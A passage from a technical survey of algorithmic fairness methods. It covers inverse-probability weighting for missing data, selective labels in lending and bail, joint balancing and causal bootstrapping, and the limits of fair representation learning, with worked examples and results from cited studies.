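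The developer needs data from outside the file to calculate the 12/7. The group's true cancer rate is enough, because only the ratio of the two entry rates matters. If a cancer registry gives a rate of 30%, the true odds are 3/7, and dividing by the file's odds of 1/4 gives 12/7. But a registry that relies on reports from the same clinics may be missing the same patients.

The correction also assumes that the missing cancers look like the recorded ones. Suppose 10 in 12 obvious cancers enter the file but only 4 in 12 faint ones, and the two kinds are equally common in the population. The average is still 7 in 12. For a faint lesion with a true 40% chance of cancer, the estimate from the file is 18%, and the correction raises it only to 28%.

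Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, simulated what happens without a correction. In one simulation, 80% of positive cases and 40% of negative cases entered the training data, whatever their group. By the formula above, a model would give someone with a true 50% chance a prediction of 67% in either group. In another simulation, 80% of negative cases entered, along with 50% of positive cases in one group and 25% in the other. The same person would then get a prediction of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. As the theory predicts, the simulated models' predictions were wrong to the same extent in both groups only when entry did not depend on both group and outcome.

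### People who could never have entered

Inverse-probability weighting works only if everyone had some chance of entering the data, a condition called positivity or overlap. If a bank rejected every applicant with a score below 500, those applicants had no chance of entering the data, so there are no records of them to give more weight. A model may still produce predictions for them, but those predictions rely on the assumption that the pattern above 500 continues below it.

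The odds correction can hide this problem. If no faint cancers reach the clinic, giving the obvious ones extra weight can still bring the total to 30%, even though the model learns that faint lesions are harmless.

Very small chances of approval also cause problems. If the bank approved one in 100 applicants of some kind, each approved applicant counts as 100 people, and a single default can noticeably change the results. Kallus and Zhou capped their weights at 10 in a study of police stops. A cap makes estimates more stable but gives too little weight to the people least likely to appear in the data.

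### Selective labels

The decisions a model is meant to improve often determine which outcomes anyone can see. A bank observes repayment only on loans it approves, and a court observes reoffending only by defendants it releases. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies in which testing credit models on approved applicants gave systematically misleading estimates of the models' accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

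Errors can also reinforce themselves. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only people with good outcomes. Retraining on those people pushes the model's one parameter to the highest value allowed, because no observed outcome would lower it.

The problem is especially serious for fairness measures. Suppose a lender checks whether its current policy approves the same share of good borrowers in each group, but can only recognise good borrowers among the people it approved. The measured share is then 100% in each group, however many good borrowers the lender turned away. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the measured gap between groups is always zero in this case.

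### Unfairness that remains after an adjustment

A developer might instead test a new model on borrowers whom an older policy approved. Suppose 100 people in each group would repay a loan, 50 with high scores and 50 with low scores. The old policy approved all the high scorers and every low scorer in group 0, but only one in five low scorers in group 1. The test data therefore includes 100 borrowers who repaid from group 0 and 60 from group 1.

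A new model that approves only high scorers would accept 50% of all the good borrowers in each group. In the file, however, it accepts 50 of the 100 good borrowers in group 0 and 50 of the 60 (83%) in group 1, so it seems to favor group 1. To equalize the rates in the file, the developer would raise group 1's threshold until the model accepted 30 of the 60. Among all applicants, the adjusted model would accept 50% of good borrowers in group 0 and 30% in group 1.

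Kallus and Zhou call this residual unfairness. They prove that it hurts the group the old policy treated more harshly, provided that policy gave the other group enough extra "benefit of the doubt". Inverse-probability weighting would prevent it in the example. Each of group 1's 10 low scorers would count five times, which would bring the group's good borrowers back to 100 and show that the original model accepted half of them.

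They then studied stop-and-frisk, the New York police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a model on past stops to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and set its thresholds so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in that data. They estimated that in the city's population, the model would wrongly target 11% of innocent white non-Hispanic people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people. A version adjusted for equalized odds had a smaller spread, from 15% to 22%.

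These are estimates, since nobody searched the people the police did not stop. Kallus and Zhou weighted the stops to match the racial makeup of each police precinct. They assumed that the people stopped resembled others of the same racial group in the same precinct. That is doubtful, because officers choose whom to stop partly by how people behave.

Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, found similar failures with other methods. In the Adult income and COMPAS reoffending data, they deleted training records that a simple classifier rated as unlikely to have the favorable outcome, but left the test data complete. The table gives the gap between groups in percentage points.

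| Method and gap | Adult, training | Adult, test | COMPAS, training | COMPAS, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalizing false positive rates | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| Equalizing false negative rates | 0.3 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| Demographic parity | 3.9 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 26.5 |

Some of the increase may be the usual drop in performance on new data. The comparison is cleaner for a fourth method, which reweights the data to make group and label independent, because Goel and colleagues tested it both with and without the deletions. On the test data, deleting records widened its gap in positive predictions from 7 to 24 points on Adult and from 12 to 23 points on COMPAS.

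Valdrighi and colleagues address the case where a lender or court keeps updating its policy. Their method trains a second model to predict the missing outcomes of rejected people. If a lender rejects half of a group and the second model overestimates the rejected half's repayment rate by 10 percentage points, the estimate for the whole group is 5 points too high. To reduce this error, the method trains the second model with inverse-probability weights and favors policies that accept some people they would otherwise reject, so that the accepted and rejected populations overlap more.

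The tests were simulations with starting populations based on real data. The measure of the gap differs by row: for lending, it is the share of good borrowers approved; for bail, the accuracy of decisions; and for admissions, the share of students able to pass an exam.

| Simulation | Four methods without a correction | Their method | A method given all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.30–0.41 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
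| Bail | 0.06–0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| School admissions | 0.14–0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The gain is large in lending and modest elsewhere, but the simulated lender made less money with this method. Starting with 1,000 units of money, it had 1,246, compared with 1,625 under a method that only maximised profit.

### What past decisions leave recoverable

Goel and colleagues use causal graphs to work out which quantities can still be recovered from the data after different kinds of past decision. In all their main graphs, the inputs affect both the decision and the outcome, and a rejected person's whole record is missing. A person's group may also affect the decision.

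| Who decided, and on what | P(Y \| X, A) | P(X) and P(X, A) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm, using only recorded information | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A person, using unrecorded information that affects the outcome only through X | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A person, using unrecorded information that affects the outcome directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

For example, a judge may be more willing to release a defendant whose family came to court. If family support makes reoffending less likely in a way that isn't recorded in the file, released defendants will be less likely to reoffend than detained defendants with the same record. Collecting more data on released defendants won't reveal this difference. Giving the judge an algorithm's recommendation does not change the last two rows of the table.

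Fully automated decisions are therefore easier to correct for, even if they were unfair. For example, an algorithm that explicitly used race does not distort P(Y | X, A), provided the dataset includes race and the algorithm's other inputs.

Fairness methods that enforce equalized odds rely on error rates, and those that enforce demographic parity rely on the share of each group that receives a positive prediction. Both quantities are generally wrong when calculated from data with people missing, because they depend on the distribution of the inputs, P(X). Some methods use P(X) directly and cannot be corrected without outside data. Goel and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs of rejected applicants, which would solve much of this problem.

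If the group directly affects both the decision and the outcome, a model that leaves out the group will learn the wrong P(Y | X) from the file, even though P(Y | X, A) in the file is right. Goel and colleagues left open whether another calculation could recover P(Y | X). The theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues implies that no calculation can recover it from the file alone, because S and Y are not independent given X.

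It also matters whether the inputs X cause the outcome Y or the outcome causes the inputs. Suppose a person's skill (Y) determines their test score (X), and unrecorded information affects both the score and the decision. The score is then a collider, meaning that both skill and the unrecorded information affect it, so conditioning on it links skill to the decision. This makes the usual estimate of P(Y | X, A) wrong, though it would be right if X caused Y.

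### Decisions made in several stages

Hiring often has several stages. A recruitment agency might first screen applicants using information X₁, such as their education. The employer might then collect further information X₂, such as letters of recommendation, and make the final choice. The employer finds out how well an applicant does the job only if it hires them.

An earlier method for choosing fairly in such a process needed the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ among all applicants, and one decision-maker to control every stage. Goel and colleagues show that this joint distribution is not recoverable, but that P(Y | X₁) and P(Y | X₁, X₂) are. Their own method, DF², uses only those two probabilities. At each stage it:

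1. estimates each remaining applicant's chance of success from the information available so far;
2. fixes the share of the original applicants who may advance;
3. chooses the people with the highest expected success rate, subject to demographic parity or equal true positive rates.

In effect, each stage sets one threshold per group. The agency and the employer can do this separately, without sharing data.

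The agency may reject someone the employer would have wanted. Goel and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often DF² differs from the best possible selection. This limit is the chance that a person who only just qualifies at the final stage would have failed the first one. It is low when the stages tend to agree and the first stage lets many people through. The proof assumes that a better final score never makes a good first-stage score less likely.

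DF² matched the earlier method's success rate among the people selected on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, under both fairness constraints. The first stage let through between 30% and 100% of applicants, and the last selected 30%. This suggests that fair selection in stages does not require knowing the unrecoverable distribution. But the stages used only a few coarse features, such as whether a person was under 25, and they could disagree more if they used real letters and interviews.

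### When the reasons for entry are unknown

If unrecorded information affected both entry into the data and the outcome, the data may only narrow the answer to a range. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of those borrowers default. With no assumptions about the other 5,780, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7% to 60.8%. Lenders estimate the missing outcomes with methods called reject inference. The paper concludes that the data on these applications cannot determine what those methods are meant to correct. It also cites a 2026 study in which repeated retraining with such methods raised accuracy while recall, the share of positive cases that the model finds, collapsed.

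In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of results that no other algorithm can improve in one respect without doing worse in another. Inverse-probability weighting can estimate this frontier if selection into the labelled data depends only on recorded information and everyone had a chance of being selected. Without those assumptions, the missing labels leave a range of possible frontiers, which can still be useful.

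Even so, the data are sometimes enough to establish that the current algorithm is not on the frontier. For those cases, Liu and colleagues show how to construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. Their result applies when accuracy is measured as the share of correct decisions and fairness as demographic parity. It could matter in US employment law, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. They had not yet published applications to real data.

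The most direct remedy is to collect the missing outcomes by accepting some people whom the current policy would reject. A bank that approves a random one in 20 of its low-scoring applicants learns how such people repay, including the effects of anything its files don't record, but it loses money on some of them. In bail or medicine, experiments may harm other people, which limits how far anyone can experiment. A fairness constraint can also slow the learning. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes a method that explores in limited steps. It proves that, under this method, a constraint that makes the classifier accept more of a group delays the correction of that group's data, because the method then learns from a narrower range of people.

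## When does balancing the data work?

The weights in the previous section restored the people missing from a dataset. Joint balancing uses weights to make group and label independent, whatever linked them. Each case receives the weight

P(Y) · P(A) / P(Y, A),

which is how common its combination of label and group would be under independence, divided by how common it is.

In the skin clinic's file of 1,400 patients, 25% have cancer labels and half belong to group 1. If group and label were independent, 12.5% of patients would be group 1 members with cancer labels. The actual share is 10%, so each of these patients gets a weight of 12.5/10, or 1.25.

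| Group and label | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, cancer | 210 | 0.83 | 175 |
| Group 0, healthy | 490 | 1.07 | 525 |
| Group 1, cancer | 140 | 1.25 | 175 |
| Group 1, healthy | 560 | 0.94 | 525 |

Both groups now have a cancer rate of 25%. Whether that helps depends on what caused the gap between them. If the clinic recorded a third of group 1's cancer patients as healthy, those 70 patients still have the wrong label. If cancer patients are missing from the data, balancing removes the false link between group and cancer, but leaves the overall rate at 25% instead of the true 30%.

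A developer can also balance the data by discarding cases. Keeping 140 patients from each row would discard 840 patients and leave a cancer rate of 50%. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the weight 1/P(Y | A), which also makes the labels equally common within each group. In its experiments, multiplying each case's training error by its weight often worked better than resampling cases in proportion to the weights, although the two are statistically equivalent. Resampling repeats some cases and drops others, so the network trains on less varied data.

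A method by Do and colleagues estimates the weights when nobody recorded the group. It trains a classifier to rely on the unwanted feature, then gives more weight to the cases that classifier gets wrong. On handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in all but 0.5% of training images, the method raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 80.2% to 95.6%.

### Equal group sizes are not enough

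Equalising the sizes of the groups or the classes, which people often call "balancing", does not make group and label independent. The clinic's two groups already have 700 patients each, yet their cancer rates differ. Equalising the classes, by doubling the weight of every patient with cancer and cutting the weight of every healthy patient by a third, would give the groups weighted cancer rates of 56% and 43%. The odds of cancer in group 0 would still be 1.7 times those in group 1, because the reweighting triples the odds in both groups.

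Balancing one variable can even unbalance another. Schrouff and colleagues give an example in which a quarter of cases are positive, all of them from one group, and a third of the negative cases also come from that group. The group makes up half of the data, but balancing the classes raises its share to two-thirds.

Equalizing group sizes also helps less reliably than many developers assume. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text models on datasets of a fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was just as accurate on older patients when its fine-tuning data contained none of them, but a skin lesion model lost almost 10% of its accuracy on images from one source when its fine-tuning data contained none of those images. The distance between groups in the model's internal representation before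 fine-tuning was a better predictor of which groups would benefit than a group's scarcity in the original training data or the model's initial accuracy on it, neither of which predicted this consistently.

### Testing joint balancing on four graphs

Schrouff and colleagues asked when joint balancing makes a model risk-invariant as the link between group and label changes. They also asked whether the model is optimal, meaning that no other risk-invariant model has a lower error. They built datasets for four causal graphs, using Amazon clothing reviews and the digit task from the first section (classifying a digit as smaller or larger than 5).

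The table gives the results. The equalized odds gap is the difference between the groups' average outputs for cases with the same label, averaged over the two labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy without the link | Worst-group accuracy without the link | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, spurious link, not balanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.54 |
| Digits, spurious link, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.02 |
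| Reviews, only classes equalised | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.54 |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.06 |
| Digits, second confounder, balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.09 |
| Digits, mixed features, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.55 |

### Anti-causal task with a spurious link

Balancing works best in the graph

core ← Y ← common cause → A → group features.

In the digit experiment, the strip of noise at the top of the image was red for 95% of the small digits and 10% of the large ones. The colour reveals A, which helps to predict Y in the original data. Once A and Y are independent, the colour still reveals A, but that no longer helps a model predict Y.

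*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the best predictor on the balanced distribution uses only the core features, and that it is both risk-invariant and optimal. The experiment's results are consistent with this, as the network trained on balanced data was about as accurate without the link (88.0%) as on data like its own (87.1%). Schrouff and colleagues could also read the colour from the network's internal representation 99.6% of the time before balancing, but only 48.6% of the time afterwards, which is no better than guessing.

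The proof assumes unlimited data and at least some cases of every combination of group and label. With a small dataset, the weights can make a few cases dominate. Makar and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays in which 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. Women without pneumonia made up only 2.5% of the images, and the formula gives each of them a weight of 7. The table shows AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

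| Training | Same link as in training | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Balancing weights | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Weights alone did not produce a risk-invariant model, since its score fell by 0.17 when the link between sex and disease disappeared. Adding the demographic parity penalty reduced the drop to 0.10. Demographic parity is normally the wrong constraint for an anti-causal task, but balancing makes the groups' disease rates equal, so a model that uses only core features already satisfies it. The penalty then rules out models that use signs of sex, which helps when data is limited.

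### Causal task with a spurious link

In a causal task, the arrow between the core features and the label points the other way:

core → Y ← common cause → A → group features.

Y is now a collider, and balancing selects cases partly by Y. Balancing can therefore create a dependence between the core features and the group that the original data did not have.

The earlier example of review helpfulness shows this. Suppose there are 200 positive and 200 negative reviews, and half of each are detailed. Readers marked 120 of the positive reviews and 80 of the negative ones as helpful. To make sentiment and helpfulness independent, balancing gives extra weight to unhelpful positive reviews, most of which are brief, and to helpful negative reviews, most of which are detailed. Afterwards, 46% of positive reviews and 54% of negative reviews are detailed, by weight.

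Schrouff and colleagues conclude that balancing gives a risk-invariant model here, but not an optimal one. The invariance may be only approximate. In the example, sentiment still adds a little information about helpfulness after balancing, even among reviews with the same level of detail. Readers found 73% of the detailed positive reviews and 69% of the detailed negative ones helpful, compared with 80% and 60% before balancing.

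They linked helpfulness to meaningless suffixes like those Veitch and colleagues had used. Joint balancing brought accuracy close together, but to only 57.4% on linked data and 58.3% on unlinked data. They consider the fall from 65.8% a major drawback of balancing. But some of that 65.8% came from exploiting the suffix, and on unlinked data the jointly balanced model was 2.5 points more accurate than the unbalanced one. Stronger evidence that balancing wastes information comes from combining it with a penalty.

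### Why balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

It is tempting to think of balancing as deleting the arrow from the common cause to A. If someone could really delete that arrow, A would be independent of the core features as well as of Y, and half of the reviews in each group would still be detailed. Balancing changes the proportions of cases that the original graph has already produced. If Q is the balanced distribution, then

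Q(core | A) = sum over y of P(core | A, y) · P(y).

In an anti-causal task with a spurious link, P(core | A, y) does not depend on A, so balancing makes the core features independent of the group. In a causal task it does depend on A, because y is a collider, and the dependence remains after summing over y. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation. After balancing, a statistical test found no sign of a link between group and label (p = 0.34) but clear evidence of one between group and core features (p < 0.0001).

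This matters when a developer trains on balanced data with a penalty for violating demographic parity. The graph for the causal task implies parity, and on the original data a model can satisfy it while using everything in the core features. On the balanced data, a model that used the level of detail would violate parity, because it would predict "helpful" for 46% of positive reviews and 54% of negative ones. The penalty would therefore push it to use detail less.

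The same thing happened with the Amazon reviews. On the original data, medium and strong parity penalties kept accuracy almost constant however strong the link was in the test data. On balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy less stable, and the models were generally less accurate than those trained on the original data with similar penalties. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty without balancing first. This is consistent with the chest X-ray experiment, in which the two corrections worked better together, because diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray is an anti-causal task.

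### A second confounder

Data often contain more than one unwanted link, and balancing removes only the one between the label and the recorded group. To test this, Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross to the digit images. The cross was on the left for 20% of digits of one size and 90% of digits of the other, and its position was correlated with the colour of the noise. They then balanced the data only on colour and digit size.

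Balancing weakened the correlation between cross and colour from −0.60 to −0.16, but the cross still predicted the digit. The network relied on the cross, and its accuracy fell from 76.9% on the balanced data to 64.7% on data where the cross was linked to neither colour nor digit. The network was neither risk-invariant nor optimal.

An equalized odds penalty, which discourages the network from using anything related to colour among digits of the same size, made matters worse. As the penalty grew stronger, accuracy on the balanced data levelled off while worst-group accuracy on unlinked data fell to chance. The researchers suspect that the network had come to rely on the cross alone. They trace some earlier failures of balancing, including on web-scale image-text data, to this structure. They suggest methods that correct for several attributes at once, which need a record of every attribute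 involved.

### Mixed features

Balancing also fails when the inputs contain mixed features:

Y → mixed ← A.

Balancing makes Y and A independent overall, but they are still linked among cases with the same value of the mixed feature, because that feature is a collider (both Y and A affect it).

Schrouff and colleagues illustrate this with a single input that equals 1 if Y = 1, A = 1 or both. Suppose Y and A are independent and each equals 1 half of the time, so the data are already balanced. An input of 0 means that Y is 0. An input of 1 leaves three equally likely combinations, two of which have Y = 1, so the best prediction is 2/3. Everyone with A = 1 has an input of 1 and gets a prediction of 2/3. Half of the people with A = 0 also get 2/3, and the rest get 0, so their average is 1/3. The best model for balanced data therefore gives one group twice the average prediction of the other,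 although both groups have the same rate of Y.

In a test on the digits, the same rule set the colour of the noise. The network scored 90.3% on balanced data, but on images whose colour was unrelated to the digit, it scored 67.2% overall and 0.0% in the worst group. A medium-strength equalized odds penalty brought accuracy on the two kinds of data close together and greatly improved worst-group accuracy. The penalty suits this graph because the core features are independent of A given Y both before and after balancing.

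### A sufficient condition

Let "rest" stand for the group and mixed features together, including any features that come from a second confounder. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing gives a risk-invariant and optimal model if the original data satisfy

rest ⊥ {Y, core} | A and core ⊥ A | Y,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, once the group is known, the rest of the input says nothing about the label or the core features, and once the label is known, the core features say nothing about the group.

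Under these conditions, the distribution of the inputs splits into two factors:

P(X | Y, A) = P(core | Y) · P(rest | A).

Balancing makes A independent of Y, so the rest of the input no longer carries information about Y, and the best prediction depends only on the core features. The condition fails in the causal task because the core features depend on A given Y. It fails with a second confounder or mixed features because the rest of the input depends on Y even given A.

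The table gives the paper's verdicts, with the penalty that each graph implies for comparison.

| Graph | Balancing | Penalty on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, spurious link | Risk-invariant and optimal | Equalized odds: risk-invariant and optimal |
| Causal, spurious link | Risk-invariant, not optimal | Demographic parity: risk-invariant and optimal |
| Anti-causal, second confounder | Neither | Equalized odds: neither |
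| Anti-causal, mixed features | Neither | Equalized odds: risk-invariant and optimal |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may work in some graphs that violate it. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee success in practice, because balancing doesn't stop a network from learning a representation that entangles core and group features.

### Tracing a failure in celebrity photographs

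Developers without a causal graph can still learn from how a correction fails. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to detect blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which about half of the women but 7% of the men are blond. They evaluated every network on balanced data.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
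| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, network pre-trained on other images | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data, equalized odds penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

Balancing the data more than doubled worst-group accuracy but left it 16.5 points below average accuracy. If the task is anti-causal, the possible explanations for this gap are a poor representation, mixed features or a second confounder.

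To test for a poor representation, they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large and varied image collection. Accuracy improved, but the equalized odds gap barely changed, so they concluded that the representation was not the main problem. They then trained on the original data with an equalized odds penalty. If mixed features were the problem, the penalty should have raised worst-group accuracy, as it did for the digits. Instead, it fell to 14.6%, the pattern they had seen with the green cross, which pointed to a second confounder.

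The researchers could not identify the confounder. Of the other attributes recorded for each photograph, black hair had the correlation with the label that increased most after balancing, but it had little correlation with gender. Several weak correlations might have combined, or the confounder might be something that nobody recorded.

This diagnosis is tentative, since the tests are better at ruling out explanations than at confirming one. Worst-group accuracy also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The penalty could instead have pushed the network towards calling hardly anyone blond, which would also produce such low worst-group accuracy with almost no gap between men and women.

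### Causal bootstrapping

Joint balancing applies the same formula to every graph, whereas *Causal bootstrapping* (Little and Badawy, 2019) derives the weights from the graph. The goal is to reproduce the data that an experiment would have given if someone had set each case's label independently of its usual causes. In causal notation, the distribution of these data is P(X | do(Y)), where "do" marks a value set from outside. The method expresses this distribution in terms of the recorded data, then resamples the cases to match it.

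If the developer has recorded a confounder A that affects both the label Y and the inputs, causal bootstrapping weights each example by 1/P(Y | A). Resampling each class with these weights, while keeping the classes at their original sizes, gives exactly the jointly balanced distribution. In this case, causal bootstrapping therefore has the same trouble with mixed features as joint balancing.

They differ when nobody has recorded the confounder, which makes joint balancing impossible. Causal bootstrapping can still work if there is a recorded mediator M, a variable that carries the whole effect of the label on the inputs:

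Y → M → X.

The confounder may affect Y and X, but it must not affect M except through Y. To build a sample with label y, the method draws from all the cases, whatever their own labels, and gives case n the weight

P(m_n | y) / P(m_n | y_n),

where m_n and y_n are that case's mediator and label.

Suppose a disease affects X-rays only through a biological marker, which is present in 95% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. In the sample labeled "sick", the method gives a sick patient with the marker a weight of 0.95/0.95 = 1 and a healthy patient with the marker a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19. It can reuse the healthy patient's X-ray with the label "sick" because, under this assumption, the marker affects X-rays the same way in sick and healthy patients. If the healthy patients with the marker mostly attended a different hospital from the sick patients, reusing their X-rays breaks the link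 between hospital and disease.

*Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (Gowda, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to neural networks and derived weights for other causal graphs. The procedure first checks whether the graph and the recorded variables determine P(X | do(Y)), and stops if they do not. One test was to detect a partly collapsed lung in chest X-rays. In the training data, 95% of the patients with the condition came from one hospital and 95% of those without it came from another. The table gives AUC.

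| Training | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Joint balancing by upsampling | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Causal bootstrapping, hospital recorded | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Causal bootstrapping, mediator recorded instead | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The ordinary network had learned to recognise the hospital, so when the link was reversed it ranked most pairs of patients the wrong way round. When the hospital was recorded, causal bootstrapping did no better than balancing, as expected from the algebra. Its advantage is that it did equally well without that record. However, Gowda and colleagues simulated the mediator to fit the graph, and real markers may not carry the whole effect of a disease.

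In *Mechanism Learning*, Mao and Little (2024) used a real mediator, the areas of bleeding that radiologists had outlined on 82 sets of brain scans. The task was to identify the type of bleeding, if any. On test data from which the method had removed confounding, accuracy was 84%, compared with 64% for ordinary training. On the original kind of data, accuracy was 87%, compared with 91% for ordinary training. The gain is hard to interpret because Mao and Little had no independent unconfounded scans and created the test set with the method they were testing. If the outlines missed some effects of bleeding on the scan, the training and test data would share the error.

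Little and Badawy combined voice recordings from three laboratories to detect Parkinson's disease. Using the weights for a recorded confounder, they raised accuracy on unconfounded data from 57% to 69%. They note that the developer must know the relevant parts of the causal graph, and that the probabilities in the weights can be unreliable when data are scarce.

Causal bootstrapping also does not help with causal tasks, where the inputs cause the label. In these tasks, setting the label from outside leaves the inputs unchanged, so P(X | do(Y)) is P(X). A dataset resampled to match this distribution would contain no relationship between inputs and label for a model to learn.

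## When does hiding group membership from a model help?

Fair representation learning is meant to stop a network from encoding group membership, without changing the data. Balancing does change the data, but it doesn't restrict what the network can encode.

An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns the image X into a list of numbers called the representation R, and a classifier, which turns R into a prediction. Fair representation learning requires R to be independent of group membership A. Any prediction calculated from R is then also independent of A, so it satisfies demographic parity. According to *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024), the idea originally appealed because a company could remove group information from its data once and share the result with many teams, without auditing every model they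 build.

The usual method adds an adversary, a second network that tries to predict A from R. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The adversary learns to predict the group from the current representation.
2. The feature extractor changes so that the label becomes easier to predict and the group harder.

In the second step, the feature extractor minimises

label error − λ · adversary's error,

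where a larger λ gives more weight to hiding the group. If even the best possible adversary can only guess, R contains no information about the group. A weak adversary may fail even though the information is still there.

Other methods replace the adversary with a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' representations. The method in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) hides group membership only among people with the same label, so predictions satisfy equalized odds instead of demographic parity.

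### Why it cannot help on data like the training data

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning*, Jones and colleagues prove a limit on what these methods can achieve. They use mutual information, I(A; R), which measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about A and is zero if the two are independent.

A fair representation is effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have encoded. On the training data,

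I(A; R from ordinary training) > I(A; fair R) = 0.

It is harmless if it loses nothing useful for predicting the label. On the test data,

I(Y; fair R) = I(Y; X).

The proof has three steps:

1. Ordinary training encodes only what helps to predict the label. It therefore encodes group features only if they add information about the label once the core features are known, which means that the training data are biased. Effectiveness requires biased training data.
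2. A representation that is independent of the group uses only core features. It loses nothing at test time only if the group features add no information there. Harmlessness requires unbiased test data.
3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they would have to be both biased and unbiased, so no representation can be both effective and harmless.

Hiding skin tone from a model lowers its accuracy on randomly held-out records from the skin clinic's file if skin tone helps to predict the recorded label. If skin tone doesn't help, ordinary training doesn't reward the model for encoding it.

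Most benchmarks split their data at random, which may explain why several large comparisons found no consistent benefit from hiding group membership. Jones and colleagues similarly tested eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a group attribute, and found that hiding the group either left accuracy about the same or reduced it, for both groups.

### Do group-independent representations use only core features?

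The second step of the proof is the most doubtful. Jones and colleagues argue that group features depend on A, so a representation that is independent of A can't use them. But when a disease is more common in one group, core features also depend on A through Y, so a representation containing only signs of disease reveals something about the group. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) object to the whole approach on these grounds, arguing that being able to recover the group from a representation does not show that the model uses the group as a shortcut.

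A network can only make such a representation independent of the group by discarding signs of disease or by using group features to offset them. One network in Makar and D'Amour's chest X-ray experiment used group features this way, so a group-independent representation can still depend heavily on them.

The first step has a similar gap. In the earlier example of selection on predictors, the bank's data were unbiased by definition, but an ordinary model's representation of customers' finances would still reveal something about their group, because finances and group membership were associated among customers.

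The impossibility result can be proved without the doubtful step. If a representation loses nothing useful on the training distribution, then P(Y | X), the best available prediction, can be calculated from it. If the representation is also independent of the group, so is that prediction. An ordinary model that encoded only what it needed for the prediction would therefore already have hidden the group, and the method would have nothing to remove.

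This argument assumes that ordinary training encodes no irrelevant information. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a network with too little data might encode irrelevant group information, and that hiding the group could then help it learn. They doubt that this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets. However, Parikh and colleagues note that several studies have recovered patients' groups from medical image models that were not trained to predict them.

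### The cost when the groups' true rates differ

Hiding the group has a minimum cost when the outcome is more common in one group, as *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proved. Suppose 30% of one group and 20% of the other have cancer. Demographic parity makes a classifier flag the same share of each group, and a group's error rate is at least the difference between the share flagged and the share with cancer. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least

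30% − 20% = 10%,

so at least one group has an error rate of 5% or more, however good the network is.

The class-conditional version avoids this cost because it allows the groups to have different shares of positive predictions. But a developer can't hide the group both overall and within each label. If R is independent of A given Y, then

P(R | A = 0) − P(R | A = 1) = (30% − 20%) · [P(R | Y = 1) − P(R | Y = 0)].

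Hiding group membership overall makes the left side zero, so the representation must have the same distribution in sick and healthy people. That makes it useless for diagnosis.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend this result to representations that hide the group only partly. For a yes-or-no classifier, they show that

share of sick people flagged − share of healthy people flagged ≤ (parity gap + odds gap) / difference in true rates.

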